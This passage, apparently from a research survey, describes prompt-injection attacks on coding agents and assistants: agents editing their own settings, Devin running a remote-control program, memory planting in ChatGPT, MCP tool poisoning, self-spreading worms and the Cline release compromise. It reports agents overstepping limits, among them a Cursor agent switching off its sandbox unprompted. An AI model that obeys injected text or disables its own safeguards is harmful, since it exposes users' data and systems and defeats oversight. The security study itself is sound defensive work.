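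An attacker who could run commands this way would control the developer's computer. Rehberger pointed out that the attacker could also spread the same instructions to colleagues by inserting them into the victim's other projects. He later demonstrated this with AgentHopper (covered in the section on persistence and spread). He reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the problem, and it released a fix in its August update. At least two other researchers also found the flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* includes a CISA assessment from 13 August that lists no exploitation, though that was only a day after Rehberger published his report.

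Storing an agent's settings outside the project doesn't protect them if the agent can write there too. Amp, a coding agent then made by Sourcegraph, kept its settings in the user's private folder, which is normally safer because most agents can write only inside the project. Amp could write outside it, again without approval. In Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, Rehberger describes two ways an injection could exploit this. It could make Amp add commands to the list of those it may run without asking, or add a new MCP server to its settings. The entry for an MCP server includes the command that starts it, so the attacker could supply a command that Amp ran as soon as the entry appeared. Sourcegraph fixed the flaw within days of Rehberger's report in July 2025.

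Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, had the same weakness. Amazon fixed it by 5 August 2025, according to Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*. A year later, the security company Intezer (2026) showed that a malicious MCP configuration could still make Kiro run an attacker's code. Kiro reloaded the configuration file whenever it changed and started the MCP servers listed in it. Intezer found that Kiro's approval prompts did not reliably protect this step. At least one real attacker has tried something similar. Security software on one company's computer stopped a planted instruction file from getting a coding agent to install malware, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). When researchers tested the file, OpenAI's agent Codex changed its own settings and then installed the package named in the file.

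Rehberger recommends that agents show each edit to the user before saving it. A narrower fix is to stop the agent from writing to its own settings, but then developers have to find every other file that needs the same protection. Rehberger noticed that VS Code would also run commands from a file of project tasks, which Copilot could edit too. Developers often use several agents on the same project, so one agent could rewrite another's settings. Researchers at Pillar Security extended this work to sandboxed agents, including Cursor, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* explains that the agents stayed inside their sandboxes but wrote files that trusted programs outside later processed, which could run the attacker's code.

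### Agents that already have a shell

Some agents can run commands without asking, so their settings don't need to be changed. Cognition's Devin works on programming tasks by itself on a virtual computer in the cloud, using a browser and a shell (a program that carries out typed commands). By default it doesn't ask for approval of each action, according to Adversa AI's *Devin Agent Security Risks*.

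Rehberger paid $500 for a month's access to Devin and describes his main test in Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*. He asked Devin to look into a problem report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The report mentioned a support tool that might help and linked to a website he controlled. Devin followed the instructions on the website and downloaded the tool, which was really a program that gives an attacker remote control. The tool didn't run at first because the file wasn't marked as a program, so Devin changed the file's permissions and ran it again. Rehberger could then type commands on Devin's computer.

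Devin often stopped the program soon after starting it, so Rehberger set up his server to send commands automatically as soon as the program connected. The commands could copy secrets or secure longer access within a fraction of a second. An attacker would gain any passwords and access keys stored on Devin's computer. If a company had connected Devin to its internal network, the attacker could also try to move on to other machines.

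He reported the attack to Cognition on 6 April 2025. Cognition acknowledged the report, but when he published the attack more than 120 days later, the company had not answered his questions about a fix. His account describes successful sessions and doesn't count failures, though he says attacks often worked on the first attempt once an agent had reached a website he controlled. Willison lists similar results for two other agents, OpenHands and Google's Jules. He thinks the flaws vendors left unfixed were mostly those they couldn't fix without making the product much less useful.

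Treating the model's output as untrusted input doesn't solve this problem. The hotel search can reject anything that isn't a city, but a shell accepts any command, and programmers routinely download tools and run them. The command Devin ran would have been correct if the user had wanted the tool, so checking the command alone can't show that a stranger had asked for it.

Many products run some commands automatically and ask the user about the rest, which only partly helps. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes how the firm bypassed human approval in three unnamed agents by using pre-approved commands. Some harmless-looking programs have an option that starts another program. If a list approves a program by name without checking its arguments (the options and file names typed after it), it also allows the program to be used this way. Rehberger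 found a related gap in Anthropic's Claude Code, whose pre-approved commands included several that look up internet addresses. An attacker could use them to send out data as part of the address.

Better models make these attacks harder but haven't ended them. GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin tested attacks on Copilot Chat with several models. He found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant but could still trick it reliably, and concluded that users must keep confirming actions for now, according to The Stack. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack that also works on Claude Code and Codex running models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The user only has to ask the agent to check someone else's open-source code for security flaws. Instructions in that code can then make the agent run the attacker's program on the user's computer. Vendors advertise these checks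 as a defensive use of AI, but they require the agent to read code written by strangers.

Protection for an agent with a shell has to come from limits on what a bad command can do. Rehberger advised Cognition to block outgoing connections by default and to ask for approval of sensitive actions outside the chat, where the model has no part in the decision. He advised users to keep sensitive data and important systems out of Devin's reach. With those limits, the attacker's program might still start, but it would have little to steal and couldn't connect to the attacker. The limits also hinder legitimate work, since programmers constantly download packages and use access keys. The same risk exists when an agent with a shell handles messages from the public, as in the real attack that compromised a release of the coding agent Cline.

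### Browsers built into coding assistants

Many coding assistants now include a browser so that the agent can preview a web page it has built or read documentation. An ordinary browser treats every page as possibly hostile. It doesn't let a page run commands on the computer, read other files if the page was opened from the disk, or control what appears in the address bar. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported that it had broken one of these restrictions in each of five products. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* describes the results, which Weizman wrote up for the company.

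| Product | What the attack achieved | Status on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A web page got the agent to run a command on the computer | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | A web page put a false address above a fake sign-in form | Fixed on 13 October |
| Claude Desktop | A page in a project read files anywhere on the disk | Fixed |
| VS Code | A page in a project read files anywhere on the disk | Not fixed |
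| Codex | A page in a project read files anywhere on the disk | Not fixed |

Cursor was the only one of the five in which the attacker's code ran outside the browser. The page showed the developer a button labelled "Start setup", with a command for the agent hidden behind it. The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the developer could approve by pressing Enter once. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, but the agent switched off the sandbox and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. The model made two mistakes, but the second did harm only because the software let the agent turn off its own sandbox, much as Copilot had once been able to turn off its own approval prompts. The attack did not work every time, and its success depended on the model.

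The attacks that read files required the model to do much less. The developer asks the assistant to set up a project that looks like a dull financial report. Following the project's instructions, the assistant offers a link to a page in the project. The developer clicks it, and the rest happens in the browser. Claude Desktop and VS Code restricted a page to its own project folder, but background scripts started by the page could read any file. Codex did not restrict pages to their folders. On a Mac, the script could navigate the disk by reading the hidden index files that the system leaves in folders the user has opened. In Forever's test, it collected access keys and other secrets and sent them out. An attacker could use these to sign in to the developer's other systems without running any program on the developer's computer.

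In GitHub Copilot, a page could set the address that the program displayed, and the program checked only that the text looked like a web address. The deception didn't involve the model, though the agent's list of open pages also showed the false address. A user who trusted the address bar might have typed a GitHub password into the attacker's form.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, points out that Forever Security's report is also advertising, because the company sells software that monitors AI agents. He adds that the company documented the technical details well enough for others to follow. Findings from another company, Noma Labs, also support the result for Claude. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* reports that Noma found a flaw in Claude Code Desktop that let a page in a project read secret files. Anthropic blocked the direct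 way of reading them, but Noma got around the fix with a background script, and Anthropic then released a more complete fix.

Agents that browse the web on their own can expose the host computer in a similar way. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a chain of flaws in AutoGen Studio, its program for prototyping agents. Through these flaws, a single web page read by an agent could cause code to run on the host computer.

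### Whether trusting a folder is consent

Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports about the file-reading attack. They pointed to the prompt that asks developers whether they trust a project folder before the assistant works in it. On this view, someone who trusts a malicious project has already accepted the risk. OpenAI had not replied to Forever's report of 27 July by the time the findings came out.

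Weizman answers that an assistant is useless in a project the developer hasn't trusted, so everyone clicks "Trust" and the prompt "provides zero protection to the user". He gives no figures on how people respond to it.

The vendors have a point, because a developer who trusts a project often goes on to run its code, which could read the same files. But the developer in Forever's test only opened a page. Claude Desktop and VS Code also had a check meant to keep such a page inside its project folder, and the check would be pointless if trusting the project meant giving it the whole disk. Anthropic was also inconsistent, declining the report that Forever filed on 23 July but accepting one that Noma filed the next day.

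Cursor's developers made a similar argument about a different flaw, which let a downloaded project run a command before the trust prompt appeared. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that the developers fixed the flaw within three days of hearing from Manifold Security, by making the command wait for the prompt. Six days after that, they closed the report as informative, partly because the victim has to download or open the attacker's project. Manifold replied that downloading projects is the product's purpose.

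## Demonstrations in which injected instructions persist and spread

Most of the attacks described so far last only one conversation. Once the user closes the chat, the attacker's text is gone from the context window, and the attacker has to inject it again. Researchers have looked for ways to make instructions survive into later sessions (persistence) and spread from the first compromised component to other agents, applications or users (lateral movement).

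### Instructions in documents and in memory

Brodt and colleagues classify persistence by what brings the instructions back. Instructions in a stored document, such as an email or a calendar event, do nothing until the assistant retrieves that document. The EchoLeak email, for example, could sit in a mailbox until a question led the assistant to retrieve it. Instructions in an assistant's long-term memory come back whatever the user asks. ChatGPT and Gemini can save facts about the user, and the software adds them to the context window in every later conversation.

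A stored document is therefore less reliable for the attacker, but the difference shrinks with use. If each question has a chance $q$ of retrieving the document, the chance that it comes up at least once in $n$ questions is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If $q$, the chance that a question retrieves the document, is 5% (an invented figure), an employee who asks 50 questions has a 92% chance of retrieving it at least once. Text stored in memory is always in the context window, though the model may still ignore it. The user can also read and delete a planted memory, unlike a backdoor in a model's weights.

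### SpAIware: a planted memory in ChatGPT

ChatGPT saves a memory by calling a tool. In 2024, Rehberger found that a web page could make ChatGPT call that tool and store whatever the page's author wanted. He reported this to OpenAI in May, and OpenAI closed the report as a matter of model safety rather than security. In June he sent a demonstration that also stole data, which he describes in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

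The user asked ChatGPT's Mac app to look at an untrusted website. Text on the site made ChatGPT save a memory with an instruction to send the conversation to Rehberger's server through the address of an invisible image, much as in EchoLeak. Because the instruction was in memory, ChatGPT leaked every new chat too, long after the user had left the website.

OpenAI had already introduced a defence against image leaks in December 2023, a check called url_safe that the program displaying an answer uses to determine whether an address is safe to load. But the check ran in the program on the user's device, and at first only the web version of ChatGPT used it. The Mac and Android apps came out in 2024 without it. A check on OpenAI's own servers would not have required each new app to call it.

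OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024 with version 1.2024.247. The fix stopped the images from carrying data out, but websites could still plant memories. SpAIware worked on a live product, though Embrace The Red gives no success rate. The text on the website stopped working in July, while the report was open, but Rehberger found another version that worked.

### Remote control: ZombAI and Reprompt

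The SpAIware memory could only repeat the one task written into it. An attacker who wants to change the task later needs the assistant to keep fetching new instructions, which is called command and control in ordinary malware. Only two cases in the survey by Brodt and colleagues achieved this with prompts alone. Other attackers, as in the demonstration on Devin, used the prompt to start a conventional remote-control program and then no longer needed the model.

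Rehberger built the earlier of the two, ZombAI, and disclosed it to OpenAI in October 2024. According to Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, ChatGPT read a GitHub page that planted a memory with an instruction to visit another GitHub page at the start of each new conversation and do what that page said. ChatGPT cached the pages it fetched, so revisiting the same address would have returned old instructions. Rehberger therefore published his instructions on numbered pages and had ChatGPT keep a counter in its memory so that it always opened the next one. One instruction changed the user's name in ChatGPT's memory, and another made it generate a picture from the false memories he had planted.

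He chose GitHub because url_safe allowed it, but he couldn't use it to steal data because he couldn't read its server logs. For that he found another permitted domain, Microsoft's Azure storage service, where customers can see the requests that reach their own storage. Much as with the permitted Teams service in EchoLeak, a list of trusted domains gives little protection if an attacker can rent space on one of them.

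Rehberger recommended that OpenAI ask users before saving memories and stop automatic tool calls once a chat contains untrusted text. He did not mention a fix in his account. The security company Radware reported *ZombieAgent* to OpenAI in September 2025. By the time Radware ran the tests described there, ChatGPT refused to open addresses that an attacker had placed in its memory. That restriction would have stopped ZombAI from working in its original form.

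Reprompt, an attack that the security company Varonis disclosed in January 2026, targeted the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot without using long-term memory. According to The Hacker News, the victim clicked a link to Copilot's real website. The link's address contained a prompt, which Copilot ran as if the user had typed it. Copilot's safeguards against leaking data applied only to the first request, so the prompt told it to do everything twice. The prompt also told Copilot to keep getting new instructions from the attacker's server. The exchange continued even after the victim closed the chat.

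ZombAI could last until someone deleted the memory, but it fetched an instruction only when the user started a conversation. Reprompt was limited to the victim's current session, but one click let the attacker ask a series of questions. Varonis's examples include where the user lives and which files the user opened that day.

In both attacks, the first prompt contains only the place to look for orders, so reading it would not reveal what the attacker was going to take. The server sends the questions later and can base each on the previous answer, so an attacker who learns the victim's line of work can ask for something more specific. The attacker may not have decided what to steal when the victim clicks. Inspecting the first prompt is still useful because an instruction to keep obeying an outside server is suspicious whatever the orders are, but only the later traffic can show what was taken.

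Microsoft fixed Reprompt before the details came out, and the attack did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### A tool description that changes another tool

An agent's list of tools can also bring injected instructions into every session. When a user connects an MCP server, the agent's software copies the server's description of each tool into the context window, alongside those from every other connected server. A description can contain instructions about any tool, so the author of one server can write instructions for using another server's tools.

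The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with WhatsApp in April 2025. Its researchers connected an agent to a genuine MCP server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages, and to their own server, which offered a tool that gave a trivial fact of the day. The tool's description was harmless when the user approved it. The server later replaced it with a description containing instructions to send WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and include the user's earlier messages. The next time the user asked the agent to send a message, the model called the trusted WhatsApp tool with the attacker's number as the recipient and the user's earlier messages in the text.

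The attack only required the agent to load the malicious tool's description, not to call the tool. The WhatsApp server worked correctly, since it received a well-formed request from an agent that had permission to make it. The user still had to approve the call, but the approval window showed long messages on one line, so the stolen text was out of view unless the user scrolled sideways.

The researchers built the malicious server for the demonstration but used a real agent and a real messaging service. Updating WhatsApp would not help, because the weakness is in how agents combine tools. An agent's software can store each tool description when the user approves it and ask for approval again if it changes. This would stop the later substitution but not a description that was malicious from the start. Brodt and colleagues list another case from the same month, in which a malicious MCP server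 stole users' conversations. Researchers have since found such servers in real use.

### Morris II: one cycle of infection

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes a worm that email assistants copy. It is called Morris II, after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988.

The attack requires an assistant that stores incoming mail in a searchable database and consults it when drafting new mail. The attacker sends the first victim an email containing the worm's text, and the assistant stores it. The text has no effect until the victim asks the assistant to draft a message to a colleague. The assistant then retrieves related emails, including the attacker's, and the model follows the instructions in the attacker's email. It writes the draft, adds private details from the other retrieved emails,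 and copies the worm's text into the message. The victim sends the message, the colleague's assistant stores it, and the cycle repeats from the colleague's mailbox.

The worm's text has three parts: a jailbreak, an instruction to copy the text, and an instruction to do harm. Cohen and colleagues define it by what the model $G$ does with it. In simplified form,

$$G(a \,\|\, w \,\|\, b) \;\to\; a' \,\|\, w \,\|\, p \,\|\, b'$$

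where $\|$ means joining pieces of text, $w$ is the worm, $p$ is the private data, and the other letters stand for harmless text. Since $w$ appears unchanged in the output, the output can serve as the next model's input.

The model writes the email but does not choose its recipient, so the private data goes to whoever the victim was writing to, and the attacker may never see it. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the aim as embarrassing the victims or spreading spam. They call the worm "zero-click", but as with EchoLeak, the term needs qualifying. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the software must still store, retrieve and process the email. A person who reads the draft before sending it could also see the worm's text.

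### What the Morris II experiments measured

The researchers built their own email assistant, mostly using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and never released the worm on a public system. They took 100 emails from each of 20 employees in the Enron collection, a public archive of a bankrupt company's mail, and added the worm to each mailbox. Then they had the assistant write 1,000 messages from a subject line, 1,000 by expanding a short text, and 1,000 as replies.

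When the assistant consulted 20 emails at a time, about one in five replies and expanded texts contained both the worm and some private data. The rate was lower for messages written from a subject line. The worm's email began with an encyclopedia paragraph about Enron, and the subject lines seldom mentioned the company, so the search retrieved the email less often. In a test that retrieved 70% of the mailbox, the search found the worm 77.1% of the time when its email opened with the Enron paragraph and 19.5% of the time when it opened with a general greeting.

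These conditions favoured the worm. Retrieving twenty emails covered about a fifth of each test mailbox, but a real mailbox may hold many thousands, so an assistant would retrieve a far smaller share. However, the scoring was strict because it counted only exact copies of the original, and a slightly altered copy might also have worked.

In another experiment, the researchers passed the worm through chains of 20 employees, placing it directly in the context window each time. It copied itself and extracted data more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh step. By the twentieth, its success rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails the model had to read. With a context of ten emails, the rate stayed near 100% throughout for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell to 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would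 respond to the same text.

A worm that copies itself exactly is also easy to recognise. Cohen and colleagues built a detector that checks for unusual similarity between a model's input and output. It caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. Brodt and colleagues expect such a detector to need frequent updates as attackers change how their text is copied.

### When an attack grows and when it dies out

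Whether a worm becomes an outbreak depends on $R$, the average number of new assistants that each compromised one infects. For an email worm,

$$R = c \times v \times p$$

where $c$ is the number of people to whom an infected assistant writes, $v$ is the share of them who use a vulnerable assistant, and $p$ is the chance that a given message carries a working copy.

Suppose $p$ is 0.2, as in the better Morris II results, and each victim writes to ten new people before anyone notices. If all ten use a vulnerable assistant, $R$ is 2. One infection leads to 2, then 4, then 8, and the tenth generation alone has 1,024. If only three of the ten use a vulnerable assistant, $R$ is 0.6. Each generation is then smaller than the one before, and the expected total, including the first victim, is

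$$1 + 0.6 + 0.6^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.6} = 2.5$$

The attack grows when $R$ is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. A defence can therefore stop an outbreak without stopping every infection. In the first case, a filter that blocked six messages in ten would reduce $R$ from 2 to 0.8.

The calculation gives an average, so an outbreak with $R$ above 1 can still fail by chance in its first few steps. The calculation also doesn't account for the outbreak slowing as infected people write to others who already have the worm, which happens quickly in an office where everyone writes to the same colleagues.

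### ZombieAgent: spread with help from the attacker's server

Radware's attack worked on ChatGPT through its connections to services such as Gmail. The attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user next asked ChatGPT to do something with the inbox, it read the email and followed the instructions. The attack spread by having ChatGPT collect addresses from the inbox and pass them to the attacker's server, which then sent the same email to each address.

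ChatGPT never copied the malicious text, so ZombieAgent did not replicate itself the way Morris II did. The attacker could use a server to send perfect copies to chosen targets, such as only the people at one company. But the attack would stop spreading if someone shut the server down.

OpenAI had by then forbidden ChatGPT to add data to a web address. Radware got around this by supplying a ready-made address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT opened these addresses unaltered, in the order that spelled out the stolen text. The rule did not stop the leak because the choice between permitted addresses also carries information.

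Radware also made the attack persistent. OpenAI did not let ChatGPT use its memory in a chat where it had already used a connected service, presumably so that an email couldn't plant a memory. But ChatGPT could read its memory first and then use the service, and a file the user shared could still change the memory. Radware used such a file to plant a rule that ChatGPT must read and obey a certain email from the attacker before answering any message. Another rule required ChatGPT to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. Although Brodt and colleagues don't count ZombieAgent as a case of remote control, an attacker could presumably change the instructions by sending a new email under the same subject line.

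Radware reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. Radware claims a 100% success rate for an improved version of the attack but does not give the number of attempts. Bugcrowd, which handles such reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack. Radware does not say how many mailboxes the attack reached, so $R$ cannot be estimated.

### Spread through shared code

Attacks on coding agents can spread through the files that programmers constantly copy from one another. In August 2025, Rehberger combined flaws he had found in four products, GitHub Copilot, Amp, Amazon Q Developer and Kiro, into a virus he called AgentHopper. Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper* explains how it spread. An agent read an instruction planted in a project's source code, which caused it to download and run a program. The program searched the computer for other projects, inserted the instruction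 into their files and uploaded the changes to GitHub. If a colleague downloaded one of those projects and opened it with a coding agent, the virus would infect the colleague's computer too.

Each product needed a different exploit, so Rehberger wrote one text with a separate branch for each agent. The branches for Copilot, Amp and Kiro had each agent change its own settings. Amazon Q already had permission to run a common file-search command that can start other programs. At a hackers' congress that December, Rehberger presented the virus as the highlight of his research, according to heise online's *39C3*.

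In AgentHopper, the language model only had to start the program. Ordinary code did the copying, so the text could not degrade from one computer to the next. Rehberger ran it on his own projects, with a switch that asked for his approval before it touched each one, so the test showed that a path existed between commercial products but did not measure the rate of spread. The vendors had patched all four flaws by the time he published. He advises developers to protect their signing keys with a passphrase and to turn on GitHub's branch protection, which can stop a program from uploading changes unnoticed.

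The security company HiddenLayer showed that a model can also copy injected instructions into new files. Its CopyPasta attack hides instructions in a comment in a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The comment is invisible when the README is displayed normally. When a user asked Cursor to build a new project from an infected template, Cursor wrote a new README with the same hidden comment and added code that contacted HiddenLayer's website.

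### Experiments on networks of agents

Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed that malicious prompts could copy themselves between agents working together. The 2026 experiments used agents with more tools and persistent files, and some used software that people actually run.

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and connect to messaging services. OpenClaw loads its operating rules from a text file into the system prompt at the start of each session. The worm arrives in a group chat and gets the agent to copy the worm into that file. From then on, the agent carries out the attacker's task whenever it starts, and passes the worm on to other agents in its chats. This is the stronger kind of persistence, and the attacker also benefits from having the text among the agent's own rules.

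The researchers ran unmodified OpenClaw on an isolated network, with five language models. The worm travelled as a web link, as an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or as text in a message. Of 2,250 trials, 63% succeeded, and the add-on had the highest success rate, at 82%. A trial could include repeated attempts and follow-up messages if the target did not immediately comply, so these are not success rates for a single message. If the 63% rate held at every step, $R$ would exceed 1 once each infected agent met an average of 1.6 new agents.

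The worm survived up to five steps. Chains broke mainly because models paraphrased the text when they passed it on. The link and the add-on avoided this problem by delivering the same file each time. OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the attack completely, but none of the public configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined had the controls that would break the cycle turned on. Adapted versions of the worm worked at similar rates on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program.

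An attacker could also try to spread a goal instead of a fixed text. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated team of six coding agents. They gave one agent a belief and an urge to share it, and let it only send messages. They wrote the belief into that agent's system prompt, so the experiment measured spread but didn't test how an outsider would get in. They counted another agent as infected only if it clearly advocated the belief in its own memory file.

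A harmless belief, a love of whales, spread through teams of agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, and the agents dropped their work to plan a whale-translation project. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The infected Gemini agents often wrote scripts to preserve the message, but they went as far as sending commands to their cloud hosting service in only one of 20 trials. Few agents became infected when the first infected agent could message only one other, which then had to convert the rest.

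In a second set-up, agents met in pairs and lost their conversations after each meeting, so the belief could persist only in files. Some versions lasted ten steps, but many changed. One began as an argument for American dominance and ended as a bland note about the computer system the agents ran on. It spread just as well after the change, but it would be of little use to an attacker who wanted to deliver the original message. The most durable versions included an instruction for each agent to copy the text word for word.

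A bias can also spread between agents without any of them openly arguing for it. In *Thought Virus* (2026), researchers told the first agent in a chain to favour the number 613, which the model associates with lions, and studied how the preference passed to later agents. A filter that searches for instructions would find little in such a conversation.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning about self-spreading ideas in the system prompt made agents almost immune, and that agents with no task of their own were easier to infect than busy ones. They call the risk real but currently limited, and expect larger networks of agents to strain these protections more.

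## Surveys of published cases and attacks seen in real use

Researchers have compared published cases to learn how attacks have changed over the years, which a single demonstration can't show. Finding out whether criminals use these attacks takes evidence from real victims, and some became available in 2026.

### Seven stages and thirty-six cases

Brodt and colleagues compared 36 published attacks from February 2023 to January 2026 by dividing each into up to seven stages. They adapted the idea from the "kill chain", a model of conventional break-ins that the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin published in 2011. Conventional attackers do reconnaissance before getting in, whereas in an attack through a language model, the model does it afterwards by following instructions in the injected text. The last column below totals the entries in their list of cases.

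| Stage | What happens | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context window | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past a refusal or another control | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The model finds out which data and tools it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text survives and comes back later | 17 |
| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
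| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets a result, such as stolen data | 36 |

Attackers can skip stages. Reconnaissance is rare because an attacker who already knows the product can write the later steps in advance.

None of the three cases from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with 7 of 12 from 2024 and 15 of 21 from 2025–2026. That makes 22 cases in total with four or more stages, although the paper's abstract says "at least twenty-one". No case had more than five stages.

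Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have steadily come to cover more of the chain, but most of the increase in their figures came between 2023 and 2024, and they have only three cases from 2023. The average number of stages was 2.7 in 2023, 3.8 in 2024 and 4.0 in 2025–2026. The share of cases with at least four stages rose from 58% in 2024 to 71% in 2025–2026, but reclassifying a single 2024 case would raise the 58% to 67%. Some of the growth also reflects changes in the products. Attackers could not plant a memory in ChatGPT before OpenAI added a memory feature, and none of the 15 cases before 2025 involved a coding assistant, compared with 7 of the 21 after that.

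Assigning the stages also takes judgement, and Brodt and colleagues say the boundaries are not always sharp. They give EchoLeak four stages, including persistence, because the email could wait in the mailbox, and privilege escalation, because Copilot mixed an outsider's email with internal documents. They give Rehberger's attack on Devin only three, because his remote control of the computer did not work through prompts. Someone with a different rule could easily rank the attack on Devin above EchoLeak.

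The survey can't show how often attacks happen, because Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, most of them demonstrations by researchers. They describe one case from November 2024 as the first with a real financial loss, but it took place in a public game. People paid to try to persuade Freysa, an agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over its money, and the 482nd attempt won about $47,000.

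### Sorting attacks by their wording

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, classify the injected text instead of the steps that follow it. Their system, PIAtlas, has six classes, based on which part of the text gets the model to act on it:

- the instruction itself
- the source it appears to come from
- how hard it is for a filter to read
- the reason it gives for complying
- the situation or role it describes
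- the form of answer it demands

A web page that imitates a user's message would fall under apparent source, and the encrypted page that fooled Grok would fall under readability. Most attacks combine several techniques, usually from only a few of the six classes.

Damianakis and Psounis also merged 20 public datasets into one of 444,498 different attack instructions. They used a language model to label thousands of these instructions, and people checked the method. Widely used tests for agents covered only some of the attack classes. In LLMail-Inject, a public competition to attack an email assistant, contestants favoured techniques that those tests under-represent. A developer who relies on such tests may therefore know little about how well a product would resist the attacks people choose.

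An engineer can use the seven stages to look for places outside the model where an attack could be stopped, such as the step where data leaves. PIAtlas is more useful to someone testing a filter or training a model, because the same wording can lead to a data leak in one product and a deleted file in another. Neither survey measures how common attacks are. The PIAtlas collection is very large partly because competitions record every attempt, and only about 2% of the distinct entries from two of the competitions achieved their goal.

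### Cline: from an issue title to a tampered release

In February 2026, someone published a tampered version of Cline, an open-source coding agent whose makers had announced five million installations. The attack probably began with the title of a GitHub issue, a problem report that anyone with a GitHub account can post. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers had set up an automatic helper to answer these issues. Whenever someone opened one, GitHub started Claude on a temporary computer, with the issue's title in its prompt and permission to run shell commands.

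The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explains how a stranger could get from there to Cline's releases:

1. The issue title asks Claude to install a package that the attacker controls. The installation runs the attacker's program straight away, so Claude has no chance to inspect it. Khan tried this on a copy of the project with Claude Opus 4.5, and it worked every time, though he doesn't say how many times he tried.
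2. The program finds little to steal. The temporary computer can't change Cline's code, and the only valuable secret on it is a key to Anthropic's service. But it shares a cache, a store of files kept to save time, with the job that publishes a test version of Cline every night.
3. The program can't overwrite the cached files. It can fill the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the genuine ones, and then save its own files under the same names. This had recently become easier. Since November 2025, GitHub had deleted old files as soon as a cache passed 10 GB, instead of once a day.
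4. The nightly job loads the planted files, which run the attacker's code. This job holds the tokens, or digital keys, for publishing Cline, and the attacker can use them to publish ordinary releases as well as test versions.

Only the first step of the attack depends on the language model. If the nightly job had not used the cache, Claude could have followed instructions in every issue title without putting the publishing tokens at risk.

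Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach Cline on three later dates, but nobody dealt with his report. He published his findings on 9 February. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, the developers removed the helper within 30 minutes and began replacing their tokens. The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan to say they had working tokens for Cline, and Khan passed this on to Cline. Cline replied that it had replaced all of them, but it had deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which people download its command-line program. The exposed token still worked but didn't appear on the npm page the developers checked.

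At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later, at 11:23 a.m. The tampered version left the program itself unchanged but added one script, which installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Zhang and colleagues later used in their worm experiments. The attack did not affect Cline's extensions for code editors.

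Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that the security company StepSecurity put the number of downloads of the tampered version at roughly 4,000. That number may include automated copying, as with the empty package that Lanyado registered. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

Rizwan describes the harm to users as low, because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and nobody took any data. OSV's public record *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) nevertheless lists the release as malicious. Users had not agreed to install OpenClaw, and whoever held the token could just as easily have sent them a program that steals passwords.

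SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the attacker got the token. Khan found that several nightly jobs had failed between 31 January and 3 February. The failures looked like the work of Cacheract, a tool he had published for attacking caches, but he couldn't tell whether the intruder had come in through the issue helper. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* claims with high confidence that a GitHub user found Khan's public test copy before he announced the flaw, and used an issue title to steal the tokens on 27 January. If so, the attacker learned the method from Khan's tests while his reports to Cline went unanswered.

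Cline has removed the helper and no longer uses caches in jobs that publish releases. It has replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular publishing job. Rizwan writes that giving a model a shell in this setting is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". David C gives developers a similar warning.

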